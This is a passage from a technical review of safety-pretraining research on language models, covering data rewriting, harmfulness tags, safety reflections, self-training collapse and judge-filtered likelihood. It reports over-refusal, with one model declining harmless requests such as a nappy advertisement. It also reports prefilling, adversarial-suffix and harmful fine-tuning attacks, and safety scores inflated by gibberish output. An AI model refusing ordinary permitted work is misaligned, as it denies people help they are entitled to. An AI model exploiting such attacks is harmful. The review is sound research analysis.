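The first is a safety score from 0 (harmless) to 5 for each document. Maini and colleagues use the higher of two classifiers' scores because they would rather flag a harmless page than miss a harmful one. Such classifiers make strange mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models the team tried, gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

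In the second step, a language model rewrites mildly to moderately unsafe documents (scores 1 to 3) in one of twelve formats, such as a podcast or a classroom lecture. The rewrite should keep the facts, explain why the subject is sensitive, and contain no sentence that would be unsafe on its own. For example, the model turned a web page offering a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains it.

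The third step covers the worst documents (scores 4 and 5). A language model turns each one into a dialogue in which one person makes a harmful request and another politely declines, explains why and may suggest an alternative. Maini and colleagues then had a model rewrite these dialogues as articles, which they call moral education data, so that the lesson would not depend on the chat format.

The fourth step inserts a special token, called a harmfulness tag, at random positions in unsafe text, amounting to 5 per cent of the text's length. Korbak's control tokens instead come before the sentence they label. Because harmless text never contains the tag, the model learns to predict it wherever text is becoming unsafe. A decoding method named SafeBeam uses these predictions. It extends several candidate continuations in parallel and, at each step, discards the half for which the tag is most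 probable as the next token. From the rest it keeps those to which the model assigns the highest probability.

Maini and colleagues measure safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with. For base models, they reworded the requests as the openings of texts for the model to complete. The standard base model had a rate of 44 per cent and the safety-pretrained one 11 per cent. After they fine-tuned both on ordinary conversations mixed with safety examples, the difference nearly vanished, with all models close to zero. It reappeared when they fine-tuned the models again on GSM8K, a harmless set of school mathematics problems. They describe the standard model's increase in this last round as almost fourfold, which would imply a rate of about 10 per cent before it, not close to zero. Their headline result, a fall from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent, matches the figures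 from after this round.

They built up the corpus step by step and measured each version after the mathematics fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate (%) | Average on standard benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw corpus | 38.8 | 42.8 |
| Only documents with score 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| With rewritten documents added | 33.6 | 43.5 |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1 | not reported |
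| With moral education added | 20.0 | 42.9 |
| With harmfulness tags added | about 8 | not reported |

Moral education brings the smallest gain of the additions, 5.1 points by Maini and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it brings the largest. Refusal dialogues lowered the rate by 8.5 points and rewritten documents by 10.2 points compared with the filtered corpus. The tags, probably in combination with SafeBeam, seem to account for about 12 points, so part of that improvement comes from a different way of generating text. Each addition builds on the previous ones, so a different order might have given different shares.

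Adding the tags only during instruction tuning was much less effective. The rate after the mathematics fine-tuning was then about 30 per cent.

### What filtering alone achieves

The Meta study left open what happens when a model trains from scratch on filtered text. The second row of the table partly answers this: filtering raised the attack success rate by five points. Maini and colleagues attribute the rise to the model's lack of exposure to unsafe text, as Tan and colleagues would. However, the experiment does not quite test Tan and colleagues' argument, because the models had already gone through safety tuning and were tested on harmful requests rather than half-finished abusive pages.

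Rathi and Radford (2026) viewed filtering more favourably in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical text from pretraining, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and found that dropping individual tokens worked better than dropping whole documents. For their largest model, filtering reduced ability on medical text by as much as a 7,000-fold cut in compute would. They could still align the filtered models on medical topics.

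The two results are compatible because Rathi and Radford measured what a model can do, while Maini and colleagues measured whether it complies. A model may agree to explain something it knows nothing about. Filtering therefore works better against weapon recipes than against insults, which require no special knowledge.

### When the changes should begin

In January 2026, several of the same researchers asked whether a model should see the rewritten and tagged data from the start of pretraining. For *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Three models trained only on harmless documents until the researchers added refusals, rewrites and tags, after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of the training. A fourth model trained on harmless documents throughout.

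The best starting point depended on how the model generates text. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20 or 60 per cent were the safest, and the one trained only on harmless documents was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20 per cent worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at 0 per cent was best for the base model, after instruction tuning and after mathematics fine-tuning. Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam needs a reliable link between the tag and unsafe content, which a model strengthens throughout pretraining. For ordinary sampling, they suspect that a model learns safety lessons more deeply once it has a basic command of language, but they did not test this.

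The pattern was different when SafeBeam was used against adversarial suffixes, which are strings of odd-looking tokens that an algorithm optimises until the model complies. Starting at 20 or 60 per cent made the model clearly more robust than starting at 0 per cent. With ordinary sampling, the starting point made no noticeable difference to robustness against these attacks.

A late start also means less safety data, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge, but quantity cannot be the only factor, because starting at 0 per cent did not always work best with ordinary sampling. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, was 12.7 per cent with a start at 0 per cent and about 6 per cent with a start at 60 per cent or none at all, probably because the rewritten documents contain facts that are missing from the harmless ones.

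### Safety reflections

Safety Reflection Pretraining, introduced in the June 2026 paper *Beyond Safe Data*, keeps the documents' wording and inserts a safety verdict after every segment of up to about 100 words. A classifier with 0.6 billion parameters labels each segment either "Safe" or "Unsafe" plus a category, such as violence. An unsafe verdict also includes the end-of-text token. This trains the model to judge the text it has just read and to stop if that text is unsafe. In a second variant, a larger model also writes a hint of about fifteen words on what the next segment should cover.

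Fine-tuning uses the same format, with verdicts inside the example answers. The model needs no special decoding method, because it writes the verdicts itself.

The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. On the completion test from *Safety Pretraining*, the standard base model had an attack success rate of 9.89 per cent, the model with verdicts 2.92 per cent, and the one with verdicts and hints 1.01 per cent. The standard model of Maini and colleagues had scored 44 per cent on the same prompts. Comparing 1.01 per cent with the 11 per cent of Maini and colleagues would be misleading, because the two baselines share an architecture but were trained on different corpora, and their scores differ by 34 points, far more than the seven-to-nine-point reduction from adding reflections.

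Reflections during pretraining had little effect unless they continued during fine-tuning. *Beyond Safe Data* tested this with prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue.

| Reflections in pretraining | Reflections in fine-tuning | Unsafe compliance under prefilling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2 |
| Yes | No | 65.5 |
| No | Yes | 17.7 |
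| Yes | Yes | 7.5 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, and pretraining more than halved what remained. The protection was much weaker in an open setting. In the main tests, the model's provider adds some of its own safety examples to any fine-tuning data and controls how each answer begins. Without these two measures, the attack success rate rose from 0 to 20.75 per cent after harmless fine-tuning and from 7 to 79.5 per cent after harmful fine-tuning.

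A model can have a low attack success rate and still write poor continuations. In one example, a prompt asks for a way to break into a car, and the model writes a garbled sentence about a wedge, judges it unsafe and stops. The output is safe, but a reader who wanted the rest of a story would get only half a paragraph. *Beyond Safe Data* reports no measure like the Meta study's win rate on unsafe prefixes, so it cannot show whether the model ever steers a bad passage towards a good ending.

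### Refusing too much

*Beyond Safe Data* also tested SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released, and found that it often refuses harmless requests. SafeLM refused to write a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style, saying it would be culturally inappropriate, and refused to help with an advertisement for nappies. A judge rated 88.7 per cent of its answers to ordinary requests as helpful, compared with 93.7 per cent for the standard model and 96.0 per cent for the model with reflections. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, SafeLM scored 13.1 per cent and the other two about 28 per cent.

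It is less clear that the pretraining data caused this, because SafeLM also had different instruction tuning from the other two models. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, although elsewhere in the paper they concede a modest effect on helpfulness. Sam and colleagues gave all their models the same instruction tuning. Their models that started on the safety data earlier complied slightly more often with harmless requests under ordinary sampling, but refused slightly more often with SafeBeam. This suggests that the tuning recipe or the decoding is a more likely cause than the rewritten documents.

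### Rewriting the document or only its continuation

A whole-document rewrite of the earlier post about the barking dog would begin with something like "My neighbour and I disagree about his dog" and go on to the call to the council. The policy would learn to be polite after a polite opening, but it would have no training examples of how to continue after "brainless pig", the opening a user might type. Filtering, labelling and the two kinds of rewriting differ in what a model learns to write after unsafe text.

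| Method | Unsafe text that stays in the training data | What follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | None, if the filter works | – |
| Rewriting whole documents | None, if the rewriter works | – |
| Refusal dialogues | A harmful request | A refusal with reasons |
| Control tokens | All of it, labelled "bad" | The author's next sentence, labelled "good" or "bad" |
| Safety reflections | All of it | A verdict and an end-of-text token |
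| Rewriting continuations | The prefix | A safe continuation |

Control tokens provide some of the same training as rewritten continuations, without the extra work of rewriting. Whenever a decent sentence follows an offensive one in the original document, the model trains on an example of "good" text after "bad". Korbak and colleagues found that labelling individual sentences worked substantially better than labelling larger units, and these examples may be part of the reason. However, they occur only where people happened to write them, and angry threads may contain few.

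*Beyond Safe Data* tested rewriting on an artificial corpus about invented drugs and their effects. Texts that say what a drug does count as harmless, while texts that name a drug for causing a given injury count as harmful. The researchers trained small models (135 million parameters) on different versions of the corpus. Removing the harmful texts left a prefilling attack success rate of 30.6 per cent, because the models could infer which drug causes an injury from the texts that say what each drug does. Rewriting the harmful texts with a warning gave a rate of 43.0 per cent. Removing every mention of an injury brought the rate close to zero but cut accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent. Training with reflections gave a rate of 7.6 per cent and an accuracy of 75.0 per cent.

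The rewrites in this experiment came from a fixed template and kept the dangerous fact, so a better rewriter might get better results. The result still applies to Maini's instruction to preserve the facts. That instruction does little harm for hate speech, where the tone is the problem, but a gently worded text about a poison can teach the model just as much as the original if it keeps the same facts.

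### No comparison with preference training

None of these four studies reports results for a preference-trained model. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving far from the starting model, but left it out because the results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Safety Pretraining*, the study on timing and *Beyond Safe Data* used only SFT after pretraining. Maini and colleagues call later alignment methods brittle, but their own experiments support this only for SFT on one mixture of data. They rely on earlier work for DPO.

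Developers can use both. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam's developers filtered harmful content out of the pretraining corpus, trained a separate safety model with SFT and reinforcement learning, and then distilled that model and a second one, trained for general ability, into the final model. The four studies give good reason to change the corpus, since the same loss produced much safer models from better data. Comparing that with preference training would require training the same model on preference pairs built from the unsafe documents in one of these corpora, then running the same attacks on both models.

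## Supervised fine-tuning on a single sample from the model itself

SFT on one rollout needs no rewriter, judge or clean data. At each step, the policy trains on its own continuations as though they were good examples, and the updated policy then writes the continuations for the next step. Tan and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, so the policy picks each token with the probability it assigns to that token. Over all of continued training, it trains on about half a million unchecked continuations, or roughly 66 million tokens.

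After the prefix about the barking dog, the policy might generate "throw a brick through his window" or "call the council in the morning", and whichever it generates becomes the target.

### A near-perfect safety score

| Model | Quality, ordinary prefixes | Quality, unsafe prefixes | Standard evaluations | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.0 | 50.0 | 47.6 | 76.9 |
| SFT on rewrites | 52.7 | 50.6 | 48.4 | 86.5 |
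| SFT on one rollout | 2.0 | 0.2 | 29.5 | 99.5 |

The model trained on single rollouts scores 99.5, higher than any other model in these safety experiments. Later in the paper, Tan and colleagues have GPT-OSS-120B choose the safest of eight continuations from each of their best models, and even these score at most 99.4. When they read the single-rollout model's outputs, they found meaningless but safe sequences of words or symbols.

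The safety judge, which sees the continuation without its prefix, rates such output as safe. That verdict is correct, since a row of commas contains no threats, slurs or instructions, but it doesn't reflect whether the text is meaningful. On the harmful questions of XSTest, a string of symbols scores as well as a refusal. The quality judge does assess coherence, and the output almost always loses, with a win rate of 0.2 per cent, or about 16 wins in 8,000 comparisons.

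The standard evaluations suggest that the training damaged more than the model's writing. All eight are multiple-choice tests. BoolQ and PIQA have two possible answers per question, SIQA has three and the others generally have four, so random guessing would average about 32 per cent. The model scores 29.5, which is possible if it favours one kind of answer, such as "no" in a test where "yes" is more often right. Tests like these usually compare the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers, so it doesn't have to write anything. If Tan and colleagues scored them this way, the model has lost nearly all the ability the tests measure, as well as picking up a habit of printing commas.

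Tan and colleagues say the deterioration is expected and describe it as model collapse, but they do not identify its cause. The mathematics of the method suggests one, though this is not among their findings.

### Why the samples carry no preference

On average, training a policy on its own samples does not push it in any direction. For a prefix $x$, the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change in the parameters that makes the continuation $y$ more probable. The policy writes $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, so the average gradient over everything it might write is

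$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first step uses the rule that the derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p. The probabilities then cancel, leaving the derivative of their sum. Since probabilities always sum to one, that derivative is zero.

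Suppose the policy gives the word "call" a probability of 0.02 after "I am going to". Each word has a raw score (a logit) that determines its probability. When the policy samples "call", training raises the score of "call" by an amount proportional to 0.98. When the policy samples any other word, training lowers it by an amount proportional to 0.02. On average, the large increase happens in one sample out of fifty and the small decrease in the other forty-nine, so they cancel exactly. The same is true of "throw" at 0.10, or of any other word. If the target were a rewrite beginning with "call", training would raise the score of "call" every time.

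The calculation doesn't depend on what the words mean, so the method cannot shift probability from the brick to the council. In the Apple study *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) derive the same result for single tokens and call plain self-training a fixed point. They note that reinforcement learning escapes the fixed point by multiplying each sample's gradient by a reward from outside the model.

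### How sampling noise can destroy variety

Individual updates still change the policy even though they average zero. Every batch contains slightly too many samples of some kinds and too few of others, and the policy moves towards the samples it happened to generate.

A model with only two possible outputs, A and B, shows where this leads. Let $p$ be the probability of A. In each round, the model writes $n$ samples, and training refits it completely, so that the new probability $p'$ is the share of A among those samples. The expected value of $p'$ is $p$, and its variance is $p(1-p)/n$. The product $p(1-p)$ measures variety: it is 0.25 when both outputs are equally likely and zero when only one is left. After one round, its expected value is

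$$\mathbb{E}\left[p'(1-p')\right] = p - \left(p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right) = p(1-p)\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Each round therefore multiplies variety by $1 - 1/n$ on average. With 100 samples per round, variety falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value after 100 rounds. The model cannot recover a lost output, because it can't sample anything that has zero probability. Rare outputs are the most likely to be lost. An output with a probability of 1 per cent has about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing among 100 samples, which would eliminate it in a single round.

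Real training takes small steps instead of refitting the model completely. If each round moves the model only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards its samples, the factor becomes $1 - \alpha^2/n$. Moving a tenth of the way towards a single sample therefore reduces variety as much as refitting completely to a hundred samples. Small steps slow the loss considerably, but on average the variety never recovers.

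The two-output model explains only part of the Meta study's results. The expected value of $p$ stays the same from round to round, so noise does not favour safe text. If A stands for unsafe text and starts at 23 per cent, then out of many such models, about 23 per cent would end up writing only unsafe text and the rest only safe text. A loss of variety also does not have to produce nonsense, since a model could collapse onto one fluent sentence.

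The model probably produces nonsense because nothing corrects its errors. When a model trains on human text, an update that damages its grammar raises the loss on the next batch, and later updates repair the damage. When it trains on its own text, the damaged model writes the next batch, and the average gradient is still zero because the derivation holds for any parameters. The damage stays, and the next random step adds to it. Only a tiny share of the possible settings of 1.4 billion parameters produce readable English, so a model whose parameters drift for long enough should lose the ability to write it. If this explanation is right, the safety score of 99.5 is a by-product of the incoherence.

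A more mundane possibility is that the software that samples the text computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. The average update would then no longer be zero, and a small bias could build up over 2,000 steps. Running the method again with a larger batch would help tell the explanations apart, since a larger batch reduces noise but leaves a bias unchanged.

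### Earlier research on model collapse

In the best-known study of this problem, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a succession of models, each on text from the one before. They found that the rare parts of the distribution disappeared first and that the output became less varied with each generation. The two-output model predicts the same loss of rare outputs.

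Later researchers found that human text can prevent this. The literature review in *No Model Required* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that the error stays bounded if developers keep all the earlier real and synthetic data in the training set. It also cites Bertrand and colleagues, who showed that a fixed fraction of real data in each generation keeps training stable. SFT on one rollout has neither safeguard, because the policy generates all the targets, even though the prefixes are human text.

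Mitchell's own experiment concerns the case where no human text is available. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 80 long documents in each generation, on the same 40 topics every time, and trained on 40 of them before writing the next 80. After six generations, Mitchell compared three ways of choosing the 40: at random, by how uncertain the model had been while writing, and by an estimate of how little each text repeats itself. For a text of $m$ words, that estimate is

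$$\hat{H}_K = \frac{m \log_2 m}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Lambda_i}$$

where $\Lambda_i$ is the length of the shortest run of words, starting at word $i$, that has not occurred earlier in the text. In a repetitive text these runs are long, so $\hat{H}_K$ is low. The calculation needs no language model.

Documents in the sixth generation averaged 0.79 bits per word with random selection, 1.16 with selection by the model's own uncertainty, and 1.43 with selection by $\hat{H}_K$. The last method also produced 42 per cent more distinct three-word sequences than random selection and a 30 per cent larger vocabulary. However, the first 40 documents it selected, which came from the original model, had averaged 3.98 bits per word, so even this chain of models lost much of its variety.

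General ability held up much better. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell from about 73 per cent to about 65 under all three conditions, while two other tests, MMLU and GSM8K, showed no significant decline. Mitchell's models became repetitive but kept most of their knowledge, whereas the Meta model lost both variety and knowledge. The amount of training may explain the difference. Mitchell's six generations took about 90 updates in total, by a rough estimate from the batch size, compared with 2,000 in the Meta run. Mitchell's model was also larger. Mitchell also cut each training document where it began to repeat itself, which removed some of the worst text even under random selection.

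None of these selection rules accounts for harm. A long, inventive threat would score well on $\hat{H}_K$, so the filter could keep a self-trained model articulate without making it safer.

### A case where a single sample helps

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on one unchecked sample per prompt, and the models improved. They call the method simple self-distillation. A model writes one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems, and the researchers remove only empty answers and one-line stubs, without running the programs. They then fine-tune the same model on the remaining solutions with the ordinary next-token loss.

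Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved 42.4 per cent of the 131 recent programming problems in LiveCodeBench v6 at the first attempt before this training and 55.3 per cent after it. The share it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 53.5 to 71.6 per cent, which suggests that its solutions had not become uniform. All six models in the study improved at the first attempt, by 2.1 to 12.9 percentage points.

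Some of these gains should be discounted. Zhang and colleagues searched for good temperatures for Qwen3-30B-Instruct on the same 131 problems, which tends to inflate the result. On a separate set of 374 older problems, that model's score rose less but still substantially, from 45.8 to 54.3 per cent. For GPT-OSS-20B, the comparison also mixes the effect of retraining with a change in sampling, because the original model could sample any token when answering, while the retrained model could sample only from the likelier ones.

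| | SFT on one rollout (Meta) | Simple self-distillation (Apple, Qwen3-30B-Instruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the samples | The current policy | The original model, frozen |
| Sampling temperature | 1 | 1.6 |
| Unlikely tokens | Allowed | Excluded |
| Starting model | Pretrained only, 1.4 billion parameters | Instruction-tuned, 30 billion parameters |
| Text | Continuations of unsafe web pages | Solutions to programming problems |
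| Training steps | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000005 |

The length of training and the learning rate are so similar that they can hardly explain the opposite results, although Apple used smaller batches.

The most important difference may be that the original model writes all the solutions before training begins, so the target stays fixed. If a noisy update damages the model being trained, later updates pull it back towards the target, much as in training on human text.

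Temperature and truncation determine that target. A temperature $T$ raises every token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one, so a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. Truncation excludes unlikely tokens. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, Zhang and colleagues kept the 20 most likely tokens at each position, then kept only the most likely of those that together made up 80 per cent of the 20 tokens' total probability.

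The theory in their appendix separates the effects of temperature and truncation by assuming that the new model fits its target perfectly. Without truncation, the new model behaves like the original at a different temperature. After training on samples at temperature 1.6, generating text at 0.9 would be equivalent to running the original at 1.44, which requires no training. With truncation but an unchanged temperature, the new model drops the unlikely tokens and keeps the relative odds of the others. With neither, the average gradient at the start of training is zero, and the method produces no signal, according to the appendix. Tan and colleagues used these settings, temperature 1 without truncation. The theory predicts only that such a model will not improve. It concerns the average update and does not cover how noise affects a model that keeps training on its own fresh samples.

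The theory also implies that changing the temperature would be dangerous without a frozen sampler, because successive temperatures multiply. If a model perfectly fitted its own samples at temperature 1.6 in each of ten rounds, its final temperature would be about 110 relative to the original, and it would pick tokens almost at random. At 0.8, the final temperature would be about 0.11, and the model would nearly always pick the most likely token.

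The method suits code because code contains two different kinds of choice. After "if n ==", usually only one continuation is right, so any probability on other tokens risks a mistake. At the start of a function, several approaches may work, and a model that always picks the same one will fail on some problems. Truncation removes most of the wrong tokens in the first case and keeps several good options in the second. Zhang and colleagues argue that no single temperature can do both. When they varied the temperature of the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct, its score stayed between 41.3 and 43.5 per cent.

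The gains do not seem to depend on good solutions in the training data. In a stress test, Zhang and colleagues sampled at temperature 2 without truncation, and about 62 per cent of the outputs contained no usable code. Many that began sensibly turned into gibberish in several languages. A model trained on these outputs still solved 48.1 per cent of the problems at the first attempt when truncation was switched on for its answers. This result is hard to reconcile with the theory, under which training without truncation should achieve nothing that a higher temperature could not. Either the new model was far from a perfect fit to its training data, or the search over temperatures missed the best settings for the original model.

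Smaller models got worse at tasks outside programming. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5 to 31.7 per cent on a test of writing shell commands. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 4.7 to 0.3 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, often because it answered with a block of code instead of a number. The 30-billion-parameter models stayed broadly stable. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy would presumably be at greater risk of such losses, even with a frozen sampler.

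### Sharper but not safer

Apple's method can make a model more reliable at what it already tends to do, so whether it improves safety depends on those tendencies. If a model already declines most harmful requests, training on truncated samples might make its lapses rarer, but the tendency to decline would still have come from earlier training.

A model that tends to continue abuse with more abuse has no such preference to strengthen. Suppose, as before, that after "I am going to" the policy gives "throw" a probability of 0.10 and "call" a probability of 0.02, a ratio of five. If the policy learned to match samples at temperature 0.8, the ratio would rise to about 7.5. At temperature 1.6 it would fall to about 2.7, but "throw" would still be more likely. Truncation could only put "call" further behind, since it excludes the less likely word first.

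The Meta paper provides a rough check on whether sharpening helps. The base model's safety score is 76.9 when it always takes the most likely token, which is the sharpest way to run a model. When Tan and colleagues instead sampled eight continuations for each prompt, the average score was 79.2. Sampled text from a small model may score slightly higher because it is less coherent, but there is no sign that the model's most likely continuations are its safest.

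The policy can learn that the council is a better choice than the brick only if training treats the two continuations differently. One way to do this is to have a judge choose the target from several candidates. When Tan and colleagues had a judge choose between a rollout and a rewrite, and trained with the same next-token loss, the model did not collapse.

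## Likelihood training on samples that a judge has selected

Judge-filtered likelihood (RF-NLL) uses the same next-token loss as both SFT methods, but a judge chooses the target, here from two or three candidates. The loss does not include the rejected candidates.

Suppose that after the prefix about the barking dog, the rollout is "throw a brick through his window" and the rewrite is "call the council in the morning". The judge rates each text five times for safety and compares the two five times for quality, and each text's score is the sum of its two averages. If the judge always rates the rollout unsafe and the rewrite safe, but prefers the rollout's style in three of the five comparisons, the rollout scores 0 + 0.6 and the rewrite 1 + 0.4, so the policy trains on the rewrite. With the same quality verdicts, a safe rollout such as "ring the landlord" would score 1.6 and become the target.

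### Filtering as reinforcement learning

In the simplest version there is no rewrite. The judge accepts or rejects each fresh rollout, and the policy trains only on the accepted ones. Let the reward $R(x,y)$ be 1 if the judge accepts continuation $y$ and 0 if it does not. The expected reward is then the share of rollouts that the judge accepts, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

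The derivation is the same as for unfiltered samples, with $R$ as an extra factor. Rejected rollouts contribute nothing because their reward is zero, and each accepted rollout contributes the same gradient as next-token training on it. On average, training on accepted samples is therefore a policy-gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the policy directly to raise its expected reward. The method is called REINFORCE and dates from 1992.

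Training makes the rejected texts less likely even though the loss does not include them. Without a judge, the rare large increases in the score of "throw" cancel the frequent small decreases. If the judge rejects every continuation that begins with "throw" and accepts all others, only the small decreases remain.

Giving rejected rollouts a reward of −1 instead of 0 would only double the average gradient. The new reward is $2R-1$, and subtracting the constant doesn't change the average because the log-likelihood gradient averages zero over unfiltered samples. With fresh samples and a yes-or-no judge, discarding the failures therefore still moves the policy in the right direction on average, although individual updates may be noisier.

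### Where the equivalence breaks down

Many developers generate a large batch of samples first and then train on it for a long time. The samples then come from an older policy $\mu$, and the gradient no longer matches that of the expected reward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* shows that training on the accepted samples instead raises a lower bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[R(x,y)\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

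The bound equals the true objective when the policy is still the model that wrote the samples, but it can fall below the objective as the policy changes. If the policy has doubled the probability of an accepted continuation, that continuation has a weight of 2 in the true objective and about 1.7 in the bound. At ten times the original probability, the weights are 10 and about 3.3. The old samples therefore become less reliable for training as the policy moves further from the original model, until the developer generates new ones.

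Picking the best of several candidates changes the objective in another way. If the judge picks the better of two fresh rollouts, the average update follows the gradient of the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself. This makes the kinds of output the judge prefers more likely, but it sets no minimum standard, so if both rollouts are abusive, the policy still trains on the less abusive one.

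A candidate from another model also breaks the equivalence, because the policy did not sample it. Judge-filtered likelihood with one rollout and one rewrite $\hat{y}$ combines both complications. If $W_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the judge prefers a fresh rollout to the rewrite, the average update is

$$\nabla_\theta W_\theta(x) + \left(1 - W_\theta(x)\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

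This formula follows from the recipe but does not appear in the Meta paper. The first term is reinforcement learning that rewards the policy for beating the rewrite. The second is SFT on the rewrite, with a weight that shrinks as the policy improves. If the policy never beats the rewriter, the training is only SFT on rewrites.

The formula may also explain why this method did not collapse the way SFT on one unchecked rollout did. If noisy updates damage the policy's grammar, its rollouts lose more comparisons, so the rewrites regain weight and training moves the policy back towards readable text.

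### No gain over rewrites in continued training

In continued training, Tan and colleagues tested judge-filtered likelihood with two sets of candidates.

| Training | Quality, ordinary prefixes | Quality, unsafe prefixes | Standard evaluations | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain next-token training | 54.5 | 52.6 | 47.9 | 75.5 |
| SFT on rewrites | 52.7 | 50.6 | 48.4 | 86.5 |
| Judge picks from rollout and rewrite | 49.0 | 51.8 | 48.3 | 85.0 |
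| Judge picks from original, rewrite and rollout | 50.1 | 51.1 | 48.8 | 84.6 |

Both variants are much safer than plain training but no safer than SFT on rewrites, and their quality matches the base model's. Adding the original continuation as a third candidate made no clear difference, perhaps because the rewrite is often nearly a copy of it. Generating a rollout from the policy for every prefix and scoring it with the judge brought no measurable benefit over using a stored set of rewrites.

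Tan and colleagues tracked how often the judge chose a rollout during training. In both regimes, the judge chose the original or the rewrite more often at first, but rollouts won increasingly often as the policy improved. Early training with this method is therefore close to plain SFT, as follows from the formula when $W_\theta$ is low. If rollouts won only a minority of comparisons for much of the 2,000 steps, the result should be much like that of SFT on rewrites.

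That cannot be the whole explanation, because online DPO used the same two candidates and the same judge and reached a win rate of 87.2 on unsafe prefixes. The judge's verdicts evidently contained information about quality that the policy did not learn through judge-filtered likelihood. When the rewrite wins, the policy trains on it just as it would without a judge, and the verdict on the losing rollout goes unused.

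### Unexplained gains from scratch

The method does much better in training from scratch.

| Training from scratch | Quality, ordinary prefixes | Quality, unsafe prefixes | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain next-token training | 1.3 | 2.4 | 85.2 |
| SFT on rewrites | 1.6 | 2.4 | 96.7 |
| Judge picks from original and rewrite | 5.3 | 25.8 | 96.4 |
| Judge picks from rollout and rewrite | 32.4 | 12.1 | 97.5 |

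The last three models have nearly equal safety scores, so the judge's contribution here is to quality. A model with a win rate of 32.4 still loses about two out of three comparisons to a weak base model, but that rate is about twenty times the rate for SFT on rewrites. Tan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the judge, which selects for better and safer text.

That explanation fits the model trained with rollouts on ordinary prefixes. At the start its weights are random and its rollouts are gibberish, so the judge should pick the rewrites, and the model should learn the language from them. Later, the judge picks some rollouts, and the model learns which of its own sentences the judge finds coherent.

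The run without rollouts wins 25.8 per cent of comparisons on unsafe prefixes, which is harder to explain. All its targets are originals or rewrites, and a model trained only on originals wins 2.4 per cent, as does one trained only on rewrites. One would expect a mixture to score about the same, or slightly more if the judge picks the better text each time. The judge also has a real choice for only some of the data, because the two candidates are usually almost identical for safe continuations.

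Of the two judge-filtered models, the one with rollouts does better on ordinary prefixes, and the one without them does better on unsafe prefixes. If selection simply produced better writing, both scores should rise together. The differences are far too large to come from the choice of test prefixes, but each result comes from a single training run, and another run might have reversed the pattern.

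Repetition may also be a factor. The evaluation always takes the most probable next token, which often makes badly trained models loop, so a modest change in how easily a model loops could shift its win rate considerably. Tan and colleagues test for repetition separately but report the results only for models trained for quality. They also report no from-scratch run with online DPO, so it is unclear whether judge-filtered likelihood is the better method at this stage or just the one they tried.

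### What the discarded samples could teach

Researchers often use the term rejection-sampling fine-tuning for methods that sample from a model, filter the samples and fine-tune on those they keep. STaR, from 2022, has a model write out its reasoning and trains it on the attempts that reach the right answer. Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) and ReST, both from 2023, use a reward to decide which samples to keep. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, STaR and ReST differ mainly in which data they include.

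All of these methods gain stability by leaving out failed samples, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* measured what this loses. Llama 3 8B wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The researchers then trained the model on this fixed set, with a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones.

Plain REINFORCE on all the samples worked at first, but by the end most of the model's outputs were malformed. Training on the right answers alone was stable but reached substantially lower accuracy than TOPR, the paper's own method. TOPR treats right answers as SFT does and reduces the weight of a wrong answer once the policy has become less likely to write it. Most of TOPR's advantage came from problems that the model had rarely or never solved. Filtering for right answers leaves few or no samples of these problems to train on.

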